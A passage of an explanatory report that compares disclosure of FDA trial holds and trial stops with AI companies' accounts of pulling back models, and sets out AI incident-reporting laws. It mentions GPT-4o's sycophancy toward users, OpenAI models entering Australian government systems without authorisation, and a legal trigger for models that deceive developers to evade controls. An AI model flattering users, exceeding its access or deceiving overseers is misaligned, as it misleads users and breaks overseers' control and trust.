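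Companies disclosed even less about refuse-to-file letters, in which the FDA declines to review an application because it is incomplete. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* reports that companies made public only 15.5% of 103 such letters and 5.4% of the reasons in them, even though the study counted a general or partial mention as disclosure.

Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for holds because they cannot see the letters. Companies have similar reasons to play down bad news in both situations, so their statements about holds are probably incomplete as well.

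### The reasons companies record for stopping trials

ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register run by the US National Institutes of Health, is the main place to look up why a trial stopped. If a trial that began after a federal rule took effect in January 2017 stops early, the sponsor must update the record within 30 days and briefly explain why. The rule covers most controlled drug trials under FDA's authority but exempts Phase 1, so it would not have applied to a trial like TGN1412's. Explanations can also be vague. In an older sample of 905 terminated trials, 77 records gave only an unspecified business or strategic reason (Williams, Tse and colleagues, 2015, *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*).

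The largest study of these explanations is *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* (*Nature Genetics*, 2024). Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues trained a language model on several thousand hand-sorted reasons, then used it to classify 28,561 trials that had stopped by November 2021. About 37% stopped because they had too few participants, the most common reason. Another 7.6% stopped because the treatment did not seem to work or the trial looked futile, and 977, or about 3.4%, stopped over safety or side effects. Safety stops were relatively more common in Phase 1.

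The researchers also found a sign that the stated reasons may be incomplete. They checked whether genetic evidence linked each drug's target to the disease, because drugs with such support are more likely to succeed. As expected, trials that stopped for lack of efficacy had less of this support than other trials, while trials that stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic did not have less. But trials that stopped for lack of participants also had less, although recruitment should have little to do with genetic evidence. Some sponsors may have lost faith in the drug and blamed recruitment. Or doctors may have been reluctant to enrol patients in trials of weak ideas, in which case the stated reason was true.

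The study does not report how many stopped trials had no stated reason. In Williams and colleagues' sample, 93 of 905 (10%) had none, at a time when giving a reason was optional. *Analysis of the discontinuation and nonpublication of neurooncological randomized clinical trials* counted 33 of 57 brain cancer trials without a reason, a far higher share. When the researchers emailed 24 of the investigators, only two supplied one. However, 29 of the 57 trials had an "unknown" status, which the register assigns when nobody has updated a record for a long time, so neglect may explain more of the missing reasons than concealment does.

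The register is most informative when a trial was stopped because of its own data. Sponsors had posted results for a main outcome in 91% of those trials, and 46% had appeared in a journal. Anyone can therefore look up what happened to the participants in many halted trials, but comparable information is rarely available after an AI model is pulled back.

### What AI companies published after pullbacks

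No general rule required Microsoft, Meta, Google or OpenAI to explain their pullbacks, and their accounts differ widely.

| Account | Cause | Why tests missed it | People affected | Harm found | Changes promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft on Tay | A coordinated attack on a weakness it did not describe | It had not foreseen this attack | No figure | Offensive posts | Return only when it could better anticipate abuse |
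| Meta on Galactica | None given | Not covered | No figure | None mentioned | None |
| Google on Gemini's images | Two faults in how it tuned the model | Not covered | No figure | Inaccurate and offensive images | Extensive testing |
| OpenAI on GPT-4o, first account | Too much focus on short-term feedback | Not covered | 500 million weekly users of ChatGPT as a whole | Possible distress | Better training, more testing by users, more control over personality |
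| OpenAI on GPT-4o, second account | Several changes combined, including a new reward signal | Explained test by test | No figure | Possible risks to mental health, but no cases | Power to block releases over behaviour, tests for sycophancy, fuller release notes |

In a statement only a couple of sentences long, Meta thanked people for their feedback on Galactica, announced that it had paused the demo and pointed researchers to the models. Meta had been more candid before the launch, when it warned on the demo's website that the model could make things up. It never explained publicly why it no longer considered that fault acceptable two days after the launch.

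Raghavan was clearer about what had gone wrong with Gemini, but did not explain how an error that users could find so easily got past Google's staff. He also declined to promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive images.

OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o rollback was similar to Google's. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, but did not mention that its own testers had felt uneasy about the update. It disclosed the testers' concerns a few days later, on May 2, 2025, along with the new reward signal, the gaps in its tests and a timeline of the rollback. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. Users who noticed ChatGPT behaving oddly the weekend of the update therefore had no easy way of knowing that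 OpenAI had just changed it.

None of these accounts describes an attempt to find out what happened to users, so even a completely frank account could only have described possible harm.

After the June order against Anthropic, the public learned more about Anthropic's tests than about the government's evidence, because the company published its results while officials mostly made their case in interviews and social media posts.

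Companies also choose when to disclose incidents that lead to no pullback. The public learned in September 2026 that OpenAI's models had entered Australian government websites and systems without authorisation in June, according to a BBC report quoted in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026). OpenAI issued an update on the incidents the following week. It may have needed some of those three months to investigate, but it released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and customers deciding whether to trust it did not know about the break-ins.

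### When developers must report an incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act require reports from developers of the most capable models.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| What triggers a report | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this greatly raises the risk of catastrophe | Similar incidents | Death or serious harm to health, property, the environment or basic rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
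| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 | A yearly report | No routine publication |

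Under the European code, developers report a serious disruption of infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15. Meta has refused to sign the code, but the AI Act still applies to the company.

The deadlines resemble those for drugs. A sponsor must tell FDA within 15 days about a serious, unexpected reaction that its drug may have caused, or within seven if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. A single patient's illness can trigger that report, whereas California generally defines a catastrophe as one incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. None of the four pullbacks in the table of company accounts would clearly have qualified. The Australian break-ins probably would not have qualified either, unless the models had deceived OpenAI to carry them out.

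The European definition is wider because it includes harm that a model causes indirectly. If a chatbot encouraged a user's delusions and the user then died by suicide, the developer might have to report the death in Europe but probably not in California. In either place, the developer would first have to find out about the death and link it to the chatbot.

Drug sponsors must also send their safety reports to every investigator in the trial, so the doctors giving the drug hear about a danger even if the public does not. The AI laws do not require a developer to warn its business customers or other developers directly.

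### Is secrecy worth what it costs?

Security is the best reason to keep some details private. If Amazon had published its bypass for Fable 5 before Anthropic fixed the flaw, attackers could have copied the method. But this reason usually no longer applies once a fix is in place, and it never applies to many faults, such as thumbs-up ratings encouraging flattery, because knowing about them doesn't help anyone attack a computer.

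Trade secrets are a more lasting concern. *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that the company that challenged FDA's rejection letters complained that the agency had failed to remove confidential details and had given sponsors too little say. Eva Temkin, a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert*, argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs broke FDA's own rules and could hinder its discussions with sponsors. FDA can fix the legal problem by changing the rules and let companies check what it removes, but both take staff time. FDA abandoned an earlier plan to publish the letters because it doubted that this was the best use of its reviewers.

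Early findings may also be wrong, as the first diagnosis of Novavax's trial participant was. Ulrich and Lurie, who favour openness, give an example of how early releases can mislead. In 2012, FDA released injury reports on energy drinks with little context, which led to a headline about 13 deaths that the drinks may not have caused. A regulator or company can reduce the risk of misleading the public by describing early findings as provisional and publishing a correction if they change.

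But secrecy also lets companies repeat each other's mistakes, which the FDA gave as a reason for publishing its rejections. The best evidence comes from a 2007 law that required drug companies to disclose detailed trial results. In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that companies then suspended more of their ongoing projects and started fewer new ones, mainly because they had learned from rivals' failures. That probably spared some volunteers from taking drugs with little chance of working, but it may also have discouraged companies from pursuing a few that would have succeeded.

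The lessons may matter even more in AI, because a developer that repeats a rival's mistake can expose hundreds of millions of people to it within days. After OpenAI published its second account of GPT-4o, any company that trained on user ratings knew to test for sycophancy. The account contained no scores, weights or code, so OpenAI lost little by publishing it.

A short first announcement, followed later by a full account, would avoid much of the conflict. Within days, a developer could state the affected version, the dates it was in use, the general fault and what users should do, then explain the cause once it has a fix. FDA could publish which study it has put on hold, whether the hold is full or partial, and the legal ground for it. Competitors would learn that the study exists, but not how to make the drug.
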